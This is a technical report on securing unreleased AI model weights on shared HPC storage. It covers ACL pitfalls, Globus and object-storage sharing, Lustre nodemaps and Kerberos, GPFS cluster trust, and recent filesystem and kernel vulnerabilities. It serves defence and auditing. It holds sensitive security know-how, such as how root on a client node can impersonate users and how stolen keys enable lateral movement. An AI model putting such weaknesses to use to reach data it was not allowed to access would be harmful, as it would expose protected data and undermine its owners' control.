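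Before the evaluation, Anna might have set a default ACL on the run's directory so that Ben could read each new checkpoint. Even with her umask of 077, a program that requests the usual mode of 666 then creates a file listed as `-rw-r-----+`, which Ben can read. The project group can read it too if the default ACL grants the group read permission. If a program requests 600 instead, the file's ACL mask is empty and neither Ben nor the group can read it, so checkpoints in the same directory may have different readers depending on which program wrote them.

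If Anna forgets to remove the default ACL, every checkpoint she later saves in the directory will be open to Ben. A long listing of the parent directory shows a plus sign beside the directory's permissions, and `getfacl` prints lines that begin with `default:`. Removing Ben's ordinary entries, even recursively, leaves those lines in place. Anna needs `setfacl -R -k` to delete the default ACLs from the directory and its subdirectories, and a separate command to remove Ben's entries from existing files.

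### Leavers, recursive grants and opened parents

A named entry does not depend on project membership, so if Ben had been a member and the project leader removed him from its group, his entry would still let him in. The entry stores his UID, so after the centre deletes his account, getfacl prints a number instead of his name. This is harmless unless the centre gives that number to a new user, who would then inherit Ben's access. Setfacl accepts a UID as well as a name, so the project can still remove the entry after the account is deleted.

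Recursive grants usually give more access than the owner intended. PDC's guide to its Lustre storage includes a command that gives another user read and execute permission on a directory and everything below it. On a run's directory, this opens every saved version of the model, along with optimizer state and logs, though the collaborator may need only one file. It also grants execute permission on weights files, which don't need it, and changes their listing from `-rw-r-----` to `-rw-r-x---+`. The guide also gives the command to undo the grant. A narrower grant would name a single checkpoint directory and use a capital X, which adds execute permission to directories but not to ordinary data files.

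Ben can use a grant on a file only if he can also pass through the directories above it. An impatient owner may solve this by setting the top directory to 755, which changes its listing from `drwx------` to `drwxr-xr-x` and exposes to all users every file below that only the closed directory had protected. Anna should restore mode 700 and then add an entry that lets only Ben pass through. The listing will then read `drwx--x---+`, where the x in the group position is the mask and does not mean that the whole group can pass.

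Even this narrow entry can expose many other files. Ben counts as "everyone else" for files whose access lists don't name him, and new files at a centre such as LRZ have mode 644, which lets everyone read them. Once past the top directory, he can read any of these files that he can find. Putting the shared checkpoint in a directory outside the private one is safer. Stripping world permissions from top directories, as Livermore Computing does, would not remove Ben's access, because his entry is not a world permission.

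Centres have less precise controls. On Lustre, administrators configure ACLs on the metadata server for the whole filesystem, according to Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*. MIT's supercomputing centre keeps ACLs but restricts them to group members.

### NFSv4 ACLs on GPFS

An NFSv4 ACL is a list of entries that allow or deny particular operations, and it has no mask. Besides named users and groups, it uses special names for the owner, the group and everyone. *nfs4_acl(5)* notes that the name for everyone "always matches", so it includes the owner and the group.

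An administrator decides whether a filesystem accepts POSIX ACLs, NFSv4 ACLs or both. NFSv4 ACLs have no separate default ACL. IBM's *mmputacl command* explains that individual entries instead carry flags that make new files, new directories or both inherit them. The "inherit only" flag stops an entry from applying to the directory itself but still copies it to everything created there. This confused an administrator at a Swiss research institute in 2023, and a reply in *Unexpected permissions with ACLs* confirmed that the system was behaving as designed. A user can therefore have no access to a checkpoint directory while every new file in it has an entry granting them access. If someone moves those files to a more open directory, that user may be able to read them.

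The umask protects files even less here than on Lustre. Dietrich (2023), in *Unexpected permissions with ACLs*, quotes IBM's manual on a setting added in version 5.1.3. By default, new files take their permissions only from the parent directory's NFSv4 ACL. The alternative setting applies the requested mode and the umask, but only to the entries for owner, group and everyone. The following table shows the consequences for Ben if the directory has an inheritable entry that lets him read and Anna's umask is 077.

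| Directory | Program asks for 666 | Program asks for 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre, default ACL | Ben can read | The mask blocks Ben |
| GPFS, inherited ACL only (default) | Ben can read | Ben can read |
| GPFS, inherited ACL plus mode and umask | Ben can read | Ben can read |

Chmod also works differently on GPFS. IBM's *mmchfileset command* (version 5.0.4) lists four settings for handling permission changes in a fileset, a section of a GPFS filesystem with its own rules. By default, chmod adjusts a POSIX ACL but replaces an NFSv4 ACL with the new permission bits. The chmod command that let Ben back in on Lustre would therefore delete his entry from an NFSv4 ACL on GPFS. It would also delete any entry that denied someone access, and running chmod on a directory may remove the inheritance that colleagues rely on.

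The other settings accept only chmod, accept only ACL commands, or let chmod update the NFSv4 ACL without replacing it. Accepting only ACL commands protects a carefully built list but breaks ordinary tools. Losen (2022), in *Changing filesystem from -k all to -k nfs4 with mmchfs*, reports that chmod then fails and that rsync's archive mode prints errors. In July 2022 a customer asked for a setting to ignore permissions given to the owning group and to everyone, so that owners could not grant others access with chmod. The IBM Ideas Portal's *New Fileset Attribute to Ignore Special Owning Group and Everyone Permissions* (2022) lists the request as "Not under consideration".

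On IBM's GPFS, a collaborator may also be able to give others access to a file. An owner can grant "control" permission, written as c in the ACL, along with read and write, and anyone who has it can change the ACL. An owner who grants full rights for convenience therefore lets the collaborator decide who else may read the file.

Software faults can produce wrong ACLs even when users make no mistakes. IBM's *IJ55167* (2025) warns of a "potential security leak or data access loss issue" for files created over SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol, in folders with inherited ACLs. IBM fixed the fault in version 5.2.3.2, but the fix applies only to new files, so centres have to repair older ones themselves. Training jobs normally write straight to the parallel filesystem, so the fault is more likely to have affected files that staff copied from their desktops.

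### Sharing outside the login system

ACLs still limit access to people with accounts at the centre. Other tools remove that limit, and the files' permissions do not show it.

Many centres use Globus, a service that moves large files between institutions. Where a centre allows it, a user can turn a directory into a guest collection and invite people who have no account there. The creator can admit individuals, groups, all Globus users or the general public. Globus opens the files through the creator's own account, so every guest can read a checkpoint with mode 600 if its owner created the collection. Any project member who can read the weights can share them this way without asking the person who trained the model. The creator and the centre's Globus administrators can see that the collection exists, but a project leader cannot detect it by inspecting the files. Administrators can disable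 guest collections or limit them to certain directories or users.

Ordinary transfers can also loosen permissions. OLCF warns that Globus does not preserve permissions and that transferred files arrive with mode 644. If a team uses Globus to bring private checkpoints back from the archive, they become readable by the whole project in Project Work and by every user in World Work. The team can avoid this by transferring the checkpoints to Member Work first and correcting their modes before moving them.

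Object storage keeps data in "buckets", which programs reach over the network with secret keys instead of a login. LUMI's *Overview* suggests it for backups, since the machine's other storage is not backed up. The default quota of 150 TB would hold about 150 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, billed at a quarter of the rate for scratch storage. Uploading a file does not copy its permission bits or ACL. With the widely used S3 protocol, the bucket's owner can make it public or create a temporary link that works for anyone who has it. A script that uploads each checkpoint from scratch storage to a public bucket publishes the model as it trains, and deleting the original files does not remove the copies. IBM's *Documentation Index* for GPFS version 6.0.1 includes sharing the same data over S3 and as ordinary files, which requires no separate copy.

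OLCF also offers personal web directories, whose contents anyone on the internet can read. Users have to request a directory, and each directory has a 5 GB quota, enough for a model of up to 2.5 billion parameters in 16-bit format.

| Tool | Who can create a share | Who can read it | How a centre can forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globus guest collection | Any user with access to the files, if the centre allows sharing | Whoever the creator admits, up to the public | Disable guest collections or restrict paths and users |
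| Object-storage bucket | The bucket's owner, or anyone with the owner's keys | Key holders, people with a link, or the public | Block public buckets and limit who gets keys |
| OLCF web directory | Staff, at a user's request | Anyone on the internet | Refuse the request |

### How a project can audit itself

A project can find most permission mistakes with standard commands. It should first check the actual modes of the directories above its checkpoints, since a centre's guide may not list them reliably. OLCF's guide, for example, gives the mode of the shared project archive as 770 in one table and 755 in another.

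Next, `find run7 ! -type l -perm /007` lists everything in the directory run7 that grants any permission to all users, except symbolic links, whose own modes have no effect on access. `getfacl -R -s -n run7` then prints only the files and directories with extra ACL entries, showing UIDs and GIDs as numbers. The team can compare these IDs with the current members and remove entries that nobody can explain, including any that a mask currently blocks. It also has to look up who belongs to each group, because an ACL gives only the group's name or number.

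PDC warns that searching a whole project directory can put heavy load on Lustre. A team that saves thousands of checkpoints should therefore scan the checkpoint directories first and repeat the scan when a member leaves or an evaluation ends.

On GPFS, the scan needs IBM's `mmgetacl` to read NFSv4 ACLs, because a file listed without a plus sign may still have one. According to IBM's *mmeditacl command*, ordinary users can see an NFSv4 ACL only if it grants them permission to read it. A project leader without that permission would have to ask the file's owner or an administrator.

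The scan also skips any directory that the person running it cannot enter, such as a colleague's private scratch, where forgotten copies are likely to be. Each member therefore has to check their own directories. They also have to list their guest collections, buckets and web directories, which a filesystem search will not find. Permissions show who can read a file now but not who has read it in the past. GPFS has an optional audit log of file activity that may show this, but only if the centre turned it on before the file was read.

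## How storage servers identify machines and users

Permission bits and ACLs protect a checkpoint only if the storage servers can identify who is trying to open it. In an ordinary Lustre installation, the servers rely on the client node for this. Mohr (2025) explained on the Lustre mailing list, in *mdt and mgt are always in RO mode*, that the system "relies on the uids sent to the server by the client". A user proves her identity once, when she logs in to the supercomputer. After that, every node where her programs run sends her UID to the storage servers, which accept it without further proof.

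### From the open request to the data

Gouge (2015), in *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration*, follows a request for a file called secret.log. The file belongs to user 3456 and group 4443 and has mode 750, so the group can read it and other users cannot. Jane, who has UID 3013 and primary group 4069, tries to open it:

1. The client node sends the metadata server a request with Jane's UID and GID.
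2. The metadata server compares them with the file's owner and group. Neither matches.
3. Jane may belong to other groups, so the server runs a small program, the identity upcall, which looks up UID 3013 in the centre's user database.
4. If the database lists her in group 4443, the server applies the group's permission bits and she can read the file. Otherwise, it applies the bits for everyone else and refuses.
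5. If Jane has permission, the client node fetches the contents from the data servers.

The metadata server checks permissions, so it needs the same user and group database as the client nodes (Buisson 2019, *Lustre & Security*). The data servers do not check the permission bits again.

The upcall gets Jane's additional groups from the centre's database, not from the client node, but it looks them up using the UID that the client node reported. If that UID is false, the server looks up the wrong person's groups and grants those groups' rights too.

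Centres can also switch the upcall off. According to the Lustre Operations Manual's *Programming Interfaces*, the metadata server then accepts the UID, the GID and one additional group from the client node. It also accepts one additional group from the node when the lookup fails, so a fault in the user database can make the servers rely more on client nodes.

The metadata server caches each user's group list to avoid repeated lookups. The manual gives two figures for how long it keeps the list by default, five minutes in one place and twenty in another. A user removed from a project group may therefore still be able to open the group's checkpoints for up to twenty minutes, unless an administrator clears the user's cached entry.

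### Root on a client node

On any Unix machine, root can run a program under another user's UID, and administrators routinely do. On a standalone computer this affects only local files, but a client node sends the program's requests to the storage servers with that user's UID, and the servers treat them as the user's own. Permission bits on the shared storage therefore protect users from each other only if none of them has root on any client node.

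The Sanger Institute, a genomics centre near Cambridge, has both kinds of user. Researchers on its traditional cluster don't have root, and its engineers consider ordinary permissions adequate there. Others run their own virtual machines in a private cloud, where they have root and can switch to any user or group "at will". The engineers therefore needed stronger controls before connecting the cloud to the same storage.

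Lustre's designers knew about this dependence early on. *Architecture Security*, an old design document on the Lustre Wiki, describes client nodes as much less controlled than servers, even though the clients "carry important obligations for trust". A supercomputer may have thousands of client nodes, and in a basic installation an intruder needs root on only one.

Root squash is the usual first defence. Without it, root on any client node can read, change or delete every file, according to the Lustre Wiki. When root squash is on, the server replaces UID 0 with an unprivileged number, 65534 by default, so root can open only the files that everyone else can. Whether it is on by default depends on the product. Lustre's nodemap feature squashes root unless an administrator changes the setting, but Oracle's managed Lustre service initially sets root squash to "None", according to Oracle's *Updating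 File System Root Squash Configuration*.

Squashing changes only UID 0. Suppose Anna's UID is 3456 and her checkpoint has mode 600:

| UID that the client node reports | Without root squash | With root squash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | Can read the checkpoint | Cannot read it |
| 3456 (Anna) | Can read it | Can read it |
| 3457 (another user) | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |

An intruder with root can act under Anna's UID, and the server cannot distinguish these requests from hers. Root squash therefore gives her checkpoint little protection from someone who has taken over the machine. It is still worth having because it limits accidents, such as an administrator running a clean-up script as root on the wrong directory.

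Lustre's audit records contain the UID and network address behind each access, including failed attempts, according to Buisson's 2019 overview. If an attacker impersonated Anna, the records would list her as the reader, and only the address would point to the compromised machine.

### Nodemaps and subdirectory mounts

Nodemaps let a centre trust some client nodes less than others. A nodemap is a set of rules for one or more ranges of network addresses. When a client node connects, Lustre finds the nodemap that covers its address and applies those rules to the node's requests from then on. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Buisson, 2024) explains that developers first built nodemaps for a milder problem, in which several sites sharing a filesystem had given the same UID to different people.

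Vef and Buisson (2025), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*, list the main settings:

| Setting | Effect on the nodemap's client nodes |
|---|---|
| admin | Root remains root |
| trusted | The server keeps UIDs and GIDs as the node reports them |
| ID map | The server translates listed UIDs and GIDs into others |
| offset | The server adds a fixed number to every UID and GID |
| squash IDs | UIDs and GIDs without a translation become one unprivileged ID |
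| deny_unknown | UIDs and GIDs without a translation get no access |
| deny_mount | The server refuses new mounts |
| fileset | The node can mount only certain directories |

A centre that switches "trusted" on and "admin" off, and sets no directory limit, gets only root squash. The storage servers and the machines administrators use to manage the filesystem need both settings on to work properly. Anyone who takes over one of those administrative machines can read everything on the filesystem.

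The directory limit often protects more than the ID settings do. With a subdirectory mount, the nodemap's directory becomes the top of the filesystem for that client node. Users on the node cannot pass through the directories above it, whatever those directories' modes, and have no path to files outside it. Since version 2.17, one nodemap can have several such directories, and administrators can make any of them read-only. A project could use this to give an evaluation team's machines read-only access to finished checkpoints.

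Machines whose addresses match no other nodemap get the default one, which administrators cannot delete. Its settings determine what happens when someone connects an unknown machine or forgets to register a new one. In The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), the default nodemap refuses all mounts, so an unregistered machine gets no access.

Engineers at the Sanger Institute gave each cloud project a nodemap that maps everyone in the project to a single shared account on the storage. Root on a project's virtual machine can still impersonate any user, but the storage maps every identity to that same account. Members of a project therefore have no privacy from each other, which the engineers accept because every member can already reach all the project's data.

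Nodemaps are easy to misconfigure, partly because changes take tens of seconds to reach all servers. When the Sanger engineers set all of a nodemap's rules at once, different servers ended up with different rules, so their script now sets some, waits until every server has the same rules, and then sets the rest. An administrator can also change the wrong tenant's settings by mistake. In The Lustre Collective's presentation, the commands for setting up the first tenant include one that changes the second tenant's deny_unknown setting.

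### Two tenants on one filesystem

The Lustre Collective's example can show what these controls achieve together. A "tenant" here is an organisation that has its own machines and its own administrator but shares the storage. Suppose that tenant 1 is a company training an unreleased model, where Anna works, and tenant 2 is a university laboratory, where Ben works. Each tenant can use 100,000 UIDs, and the server adds a different offset for each:

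stored UID = local UID + offset

| | Company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Client node addresses | 10.100.101.0–255 | 10.100.102.0–255 |
| Directory on the storage | /tenants/tenant1 | /tenants/tenant2 |
| Local UIDs | 0–99,999 | 0–99,999 |
| Offset | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Stored UIDs | 100,000–199,999 | 200,000–299,999 |
| Local UID 1000 | Anna, stored as 101,000 | Ben, stored as 201,000 |
| Local root | Stored as 100,000 | Stored as 200,000 |

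Anna and Ben both have UID 1000 on their own machines, but the storage distinguishes them. Each can see and reach only their own organisation's directory. Lustre does not allow offset ranges to overlap, so the two tenants' administrators can create accounts without comparing account lists. Before version 2.17 introduced offsets, a storage administrator had to define and maintain the mappings in lists, which Buisson's 2024 presentation describes as a heavy burden.

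The subdirectory mount keeps Ben from reading a checkpoint with mode 644, which the offset alone would not do. If someone mistakenly gives the laboratory access to a directory too high in the tree, the offset provides a second barrier for files with mode 600.

An intruder who gains root on one of the laboratory's machines can read and change everything in /tenants/tenant2, including files that Ben has closed to his colleagues, because the nodemap in this example lets each tenant's root manage that tenant's files. The intruder can also act under any of the laboratory's 100,000 UIDs, but the server maps each of them to a number between 200,000 and 299,999, and none of those numbers belongs to anyone at the company. The machine also cannot mount the company's directory, so the intruder cannot read Anna's checkpoint. On the same storage without nodemaps, the intruder could have read it by using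 her UID, even with root squash.

If the intruder takes over one of the company's machines instead, every checkpoint the company keeps on this storage is exposed, because the controls separate tenants only from each other. A company that wants to protect its training team's files from a compromise elsewhere in the company needs a separate nodemap and directory for the team's machines.

This separation holds only if the server assigns each machine to the right tenant. Both the nodemap lookup and the table above rely on the machine's network address, which a user with root access to that machine can normally change.

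### Proving which machine is calling

A centre can make addresses trustworthy by controlling the machines or the network. Buisson (2025) notes in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* that users without root cannot change a client node's Lustre configuration. If users have root, the centre can put each tenant on its own virtual network, as in The Lustre Collective's example. Traffic from the laboratory then cannot arrive on the company's network, whatever address it carries. Similarly, the centre can place routers that users cannot log in to between the tenants and the storage. The Sanger Institute filters traffic at several points in this way.

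Lustre can also require machines to authenticate with a shared secret key. The administrator creates a key for each nodemap and installs it on the servers and on that tenant's client nodes. When a machine connects, it uses its key to compute a code from the connection request. The server looks up the nodemap for the machine's address, repeats the calculation with that nodemap's key, and refuses the connection if the results differ. It would refuse a laboratory machine that had taken one of the company's addresses, because that machine holds the laboratory's key.

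A shared key proves which tenant a machine belongs to, but not who is using it. Someone with root access on the laboratory's machine has a valid key and can still act as Ben. Kerberos, a standard system in which a central server issues credentials, requires them from each user as well as each machine, so root cannot act as Ben just by using his UID.

Even Kerberos cannot fully protect people who use a compromised machine. If Ben runs a job there, root can obtain the credentials his programs use, and *Architecture Security* warned that a compromised client might steal passwords. With Kerberos, a compromised machine therefore exposes only the users who have worked on it, rather than everyone. This may not help a training run much, because the job that writes the checkpoints needs valid credentials on its nodes for weeks or months.

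Both methods offer several levels of protection for the traffic that follows authentication. The table lists the Kerberos modes from Buisson's *Lustre and Kerberos* (2015) and the shared-key modes from the Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption*.

| Kerberos | Shared key | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| krb5n | skn | Proves identity when connecting |
| krb5a | ska | Also detects some tampering with requests |
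| krb5i | ski | Also detects tampering with file contents in transit |
| krb5p | skpi | Also encrypts requests and file contents in transit |

Many sites do without this proof. According to Buisson (2018), sites that don't already use Kerberos for logins find it too difficult to introduce for Lustre, and putting credentials into virtual machines and containers is complicated. Shared keys were meant to be easier because they need no external server and no action from users.

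Lustre servers can also refuse client nodes that do not report the expected policy for SELinux, a Linux security system that restricts what programs may do. The client node reports its own policy, as it does UIDs, so the check is better at finding misconfigured machines than compromised ones.

### New ways to assign nodes to tenants

Address ranges work well for tenants who keep the same machines for months, but poorly where a scheduler reassigns a node to a different project within a day or where containers from several tenants share a node. The Lustre Collective lists the limit of one tenant per client node as a remaining problem.

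In 2025, Buisson proposed identifying the tenant by key instead of address. The client node sends a fingerprint of the nodemap's name, and the server checks that the node holds the matching key. Administrators could move a machine to another tenant by changing its key, without editing address ranges, and could remove a tenant by deleting its key from the servers. As of September 2025, the method was unfinished and lacked Kerberos support. In a 2026 presentation, the Lustre Collective said it expects the method to allow several tenants on one node.

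Identification by key also creates a new risk, because a stolen copy of a tenant's key would work from any machine that can reach the storage network. Buisson plans to let administrators paste keys as text and store them in a file at the mount point, which is convenient but makes stray copies more likely. A centre that adopts the method would be wise to keep its network separation, and it could still ban individual addresses.

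*Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) proposes a larger change for cloud services. A client node would present a token from the cloud provider's identity system when it mounts the filesystem. The server would check the token and tie the connection to one Lustre project ID, a number that administrators normally attach to directories for storage quotas. It would then refuse access to any file with a different project ID, whatever UID the node reported, so root on the node could not get around the restriction by changing users. Wang expects the feature to appear in Lustre 2.18. After the initial check, the node's requests would not be signed or encrypted, so the design still depends on a network where others cannot interfere with the connection.

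Dynamic nodemaps, a feature of version 2.17, are also useful on ordinary supercomputers. They let a scheduler create rules for the nodes of a single job, which could limit a training job's nodes to its project's directory while the job runs. These rules exist only in the servers' memory and disappear when a server restarts or an administrator changes the permanent nodemaps, so the permanent rules should be safe on their own.

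The other feature lets administrators ban individual addresses. After a break-in, they can block a client node immediately, even if the node has already mounted the filesystem and they cannot shut it down. Setting `deny_mount` is not enough because it stops only new mounts.

### How GPFS trusts clusters

GPFS relies on client nodes in much the same way. IBM's *Remote user access to a GPFS file system* uses the example of Jane Doe, who has UID 1001 on one node and must have the same UID on every other node in the cluster, because GPFS uses the UID to decide which files she owns.

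The main boundary in GPFS is the cluster, a set of nodes under common administration. A cluster that owns a filesystem can let another cluster mount it once their administrators exchange public keys. Like Lustre's shared-secret key, which has a similar role, the public key does not identify the user. It only authenticates the connecting cluster.

For remote clusters, GPFS offers root squash and ID remapping. With root squash, the owning cluster can treat the remote root as an unprivileged user such as "nobody", overriding any remapping. The remote cluster's administrator can set up remapping so that people with different UIDs at two sites can reach their files. IBM describes root squash as a security feature and remapping as a convenience. Because the remote administrator sets up remapping, it cannot replace Lustre's ID offsets, which the storage administrator controls.

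Since version 5.1.4, the owning cluster can also restrict a remote cluster to certain filesets, the GPFS counterpart of a subdirectory mount. IBM's *Fileset access control for remote clusters* warns that this is not "a hard security boundary" and that the owner must fully trust the remote root administrator. *GPFS encryption with multiple remote tenants* explains that the client enforces the restriction, so a rogue client could override it.

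The same weakness affects read-only access. IBM's *multicluster security* (2017), the GPFS team's reply to a NASA administrator, explains that the servers check only that a request comes from an authorised cluster. Ordinary users cannot send such requests because they cannot read the cluster's private key. The team conceded that root on the remote cluster might be able to get around the other restrictions.

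If the company and the laboratory had separate filesets on one GPFS filesystem, a root compromise at the laboratory could therefore endanger the company's checkpoints. Lustre differs because its servers apply the nodemap. IBM's multi-tenancy guide for version 6.0 recommends giving each tenant a separate filesystem where strict isolation matters, and a separate encryption key in either case.

| | One fileset per tenant | One filesystem per tenant |
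|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Weaker; depends on trusting each tenant's root | Stronger |
| Limit in version 6.0 | 31 tenant clusters per filesystem | 256 filesystems per cluster |
| Adding capacity | Change a quota | Add disks |

The guide recommends filesets for environments with hundreds or thousands of tenants, but version 6.0 supports only 31 tenant clusters per filesystem. IBM intends to raise the limit.

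IBM is also reducing the number of people who need root. Its older administrative commands require root privileges and SSH connections between nodes. A newer interface can give an administrator rights over a single filesystem or fileset without root on any machine, although in version 6.0 it covers only some tasks.

### Costs and adoption

Nodemaps appear to have almost no effect on speed. The Sanger engineers connected one physical machine to the same Lustre filesystem with and without a nodemap and found no significant difference. They tested only long sequential reads and writes, so the result is relevant to training runs, which handle checkpoints this way, but it doesn't cover workloads with many small files. DDN's *A Deep Dive into Secure Multi-Tenancy on Lustre File System* also reports no slowdown and explains that Lustre determines which tenant a machine belongs to only when the machine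 mounts the filesystem. That explanation is incomplete because the servers still have to translate UIDs afterwards, but the Sanger measurement supports the conclusion for large files.

Encrypting the traffic slows reads and writes. In June 2018 a Lustre user named Mark compared two small Lustre systems on Amazon's cloud, one of which used the shared-key mode that encrypts everything. Encryption reduced read speed by 81% and write speed by 53%. At those rates, a checkpoint that normally takes 30 seconds to save would take 64 seconds, and reading it back after a crash would take about five times as long as usual. The test is old, used one data server, and ran the encryption in software, so the slowdown on a current supercomputer could be quite different.

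Diprose (2022) tested the Kerberos modes on 46 virtual machines and wrote of krb5p, the mode that encrypts every packet, that "performance sucks". Diprose preferred to encrypt files on the client node before they reach the network, which also protects them on disk. Only krb5p has the encryption overhead that leads Wang to reject Kerberos for cloud use. A centre that mainly wants to know which machine is calling can use a mode without encryption.

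Information about how many centres use these controls is scarce. The Sanger Institute runs its production DNA sequencing on storage with nodemaps. Buisson's 2018 presentation describes a working system at Uppsala, and *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre* (Ihara, 2023) describes a customer that merged several organisations' filesystems into one and kept their data separate. *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023) reports that customers are asking for strong authentication because of legal requirements and shared filesystems. These accounts come mostly from developers and vendors, who tend to present successful installations, and none gives the number of centres using the controls.

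No public survey seems to count how many supercomputing centres use nodemaps, Kerberos or shared keys. Users cannot check their own centre's settings with `ls` or `getfacl`, because the settings are on the servers. A project that plans to store unreleased weights has to ask the centre who can obtain root on any client node, and whether the servers would limit what that person could read.

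## Kernel flaws, filesystem flaws and stolen accounts

In May 2020 intruders broke into nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. They logged in with credentials stolen from members of universities, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a summary by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Supercomputer users normally log in with SSH, a program for reaching a remote machine, which accepts a password or a private key. The key is a small file that proves who the user is, so anyone with a copy may be able to log in as its owner.

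The University of Edinburgh was the first to report a break-in. It shut down its ARCHER supercomputer and reset users' SSH passwords, according to IT Security Guru's *European supercomputers hacked to mine cryptocurrency* (2020). Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists other centres that reported incidents, including LRZ, whose top directories are closed, and CSCS, where the Apertus team later trained its models. CSCS closed external access to its machines "until having restored a safe environment", as quoted in *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*.

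EGI, a federation of research computing centres, wrote that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reports that the security company Cado traced the credentials to universities in Canada, China and Poland. Cado believed that the intruders had used a known Linux kernel flaw, catalogued as CVE-2019-15666, to install software that mined the cryptocurrency Monero. In one case the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. Computing repeats a claim that the intruders had root access at one or more sites.

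These intruders wanted processor time and had little reason to open anyone's files. But someone with Anna's key could copy every checkpoint she can read without bypassing any permissions.

A break-in at the Fugaku supercomputer in November 2026 put many more accounts at risk. Fugaku, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, was the world's top-ranked supercomputer from 2020 to 2022. Intruders attacked it between 10 and 13 November through a web page that displayed its operating data, according to ServerNews' *Японский суперкомпьютер Fugaku взломали через страницу мониторинга* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported on 21 November, in *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer*, that the intruders had planted malware and taken credentials for over 4,500 users, and that RIKEN did not know what had left its network.

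RIKEN has also disclosed the theft of hundreds of private keys from Fugaku, some of them for other supercomputers and cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku украдены сотни закрытых ключей* (2026). The thieves could therefore move from one centre to another, as attackers did in 2020. A project with unreleased weights at another centre should replace any key that its members stored on Fugaku.

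### A Lustre flaw that bypassed permissions

An intruder with a stolen account has only its owner's rights. CVE-2023-51786, a flaw in Lustre, could let any user access files and directories that their UID and GIDs should not allow. Ben might have been able to read Anna's checkpoint even if it had mode 600.

The flaw required particular combinations of server, client and kernel versions. *CVE-2023-51786* (daniel, 2024), a post to a security mailing list, gives the affected versions as 2.14 to 2.15.3 for servers and 2.12 to 2.15.3 for clients. The flaw also required user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a program its own private numbering of users. DDN's commercial version of Lustre had the flaw too, including releases based on 2.12. The supercomputer maker Eviden rated the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 in *EXAScaler and Lustre User Namespace Security Exploit* (2024), and explained that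 it resulted from two separate faults combined.

Subdirectory mounts limited the damage, because the flaw gave no access outside the directory a client node had mounted. If a company and a university laboratory shared the storage but each mounted only its own directory, nobody at the laboratory could have used the flaw to reach the company's checkpoints, though any company employee might have.

Lustre's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.15.4, but they were slow to tell administrators why the update mattered:

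| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2023 | Release of the fixed version |
| 19 January 2024 | Eviden's public bulletin |
| 27 February 2024 | Announcement on the Lustre mailing list |
| 5 March 2024 | EGI's advisory to its sites |

An administrator who relied on the Lustre list had no warning for 66 days after the fix came out. Developers sometimes stay quiet so that vendors can update their customers before attackers learn of a flaw. That justification is weak for the last 39 days, when Eviden's bulletin was already public. Quiet fixes in open-source software are also risky because anyone can read the changed code. The Hacker News (2026) quoted someone who wrote a Linux exploit in May 2026 after working it out from a public fix, and who called this "standard practice". The Lustre flaw may have been harder to work out this way, because daniel looked for the exact change and could not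 find it. Eviden knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

According to the Lustre announcement, a centre could protect itself by updating all its client nodes, updating its servers or switching off user namespaces. Updating the servers is the most dependable, since a centre has far fewer of them and missing a single client node could leave the flaw exploitable. Switching off user namespaces is quick, but EGI's *HIGH risk vulnerability in Lustre* (2024) notes that some jobs need them to run containers, which package a program with the software it depends on.

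### Narrower faults in GPFS

IBM's recent advisories for GPFS describe less sweeping faults:

| Flaw | Effect | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-36104 | Wrong permissions inherited over SMB let logged-in users read other people's files | 5.2.3.0–5.2.3.1 | 5.2.3.2 |
| CVE-2025-14604 | Certain directory ACLs gave execute permission to unintended users | 5.2.3.0–5.2.3.5 and 6.0.0.0–6.0.0.1 | 5.2.3.6 and 6.0.0.2 |
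| CVE-2026-19483 and CVE-2026-13460 | The management interface could disclose secrets, including an administrator's password, in its logs | Releases before the fixes | 5.2.3.9 and 6.0.1.1 |

The SMB flaw described in IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2025) appears to be the fault in inherited ACLs that centres must repair by hand on older files. The execute-permission flaw listed in CVELogic's *CVE-2025-14604* (2026) would matter most for checkpoints if it let people pass through a closed directory to readable files inside, but the entry does not specify this. The password-logging flaw, which IBM fixed in 2026, could have exposed much more, because anyone who read the log could have gained administrator rights.

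### The kernel flaws of 2026

The kernel is the core of Linux and controls what each program can do. In 2026 researchers published a series of kernel flaws that gave ordinary users root access or let them read protected system files. To exploit these flaws, an attacker must be able to run a program on the machine. This is a real obstacle on a company's web server, but supercomputers are designed to let thousands of people run programs.

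The first was Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, which let any local user become root. Researchers reported it to the Linux security team on 23 March, and developers fixed the main version of the kernel on 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Most centres get kernel fixes through a distributor such as Red Hat or Ubuntu. The flaw affected every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017, and no distributor had shipped a fixed package when it became public on 29 April. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) recommended disabling the faulty component, part of the kernel's cryptography interface, until fixes arrived.

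Exploits for Dirty Frag, CVE-2026-43284, appeared on 7 May, also before official patches. Berkeley Lab (2026) advised its staff to assume that every Linux system was vulnerable and to disable three kernel modules that most servers do not use. A variant called Fragnesia, CVE-2026-46300, followed on 13 May. It also gave ordinary users root access, and the same temporary measure blocked it.

CVE-2026-46333, which EGI reported on 15 May, let an ordinary user read confidential system files, including a machine's own private SSH keys and its file of hashed passwords. Installing a patched kernel prevents further reads, but stolen keys still work, so a centre that suspects an attack also has to replace the machine's keys.

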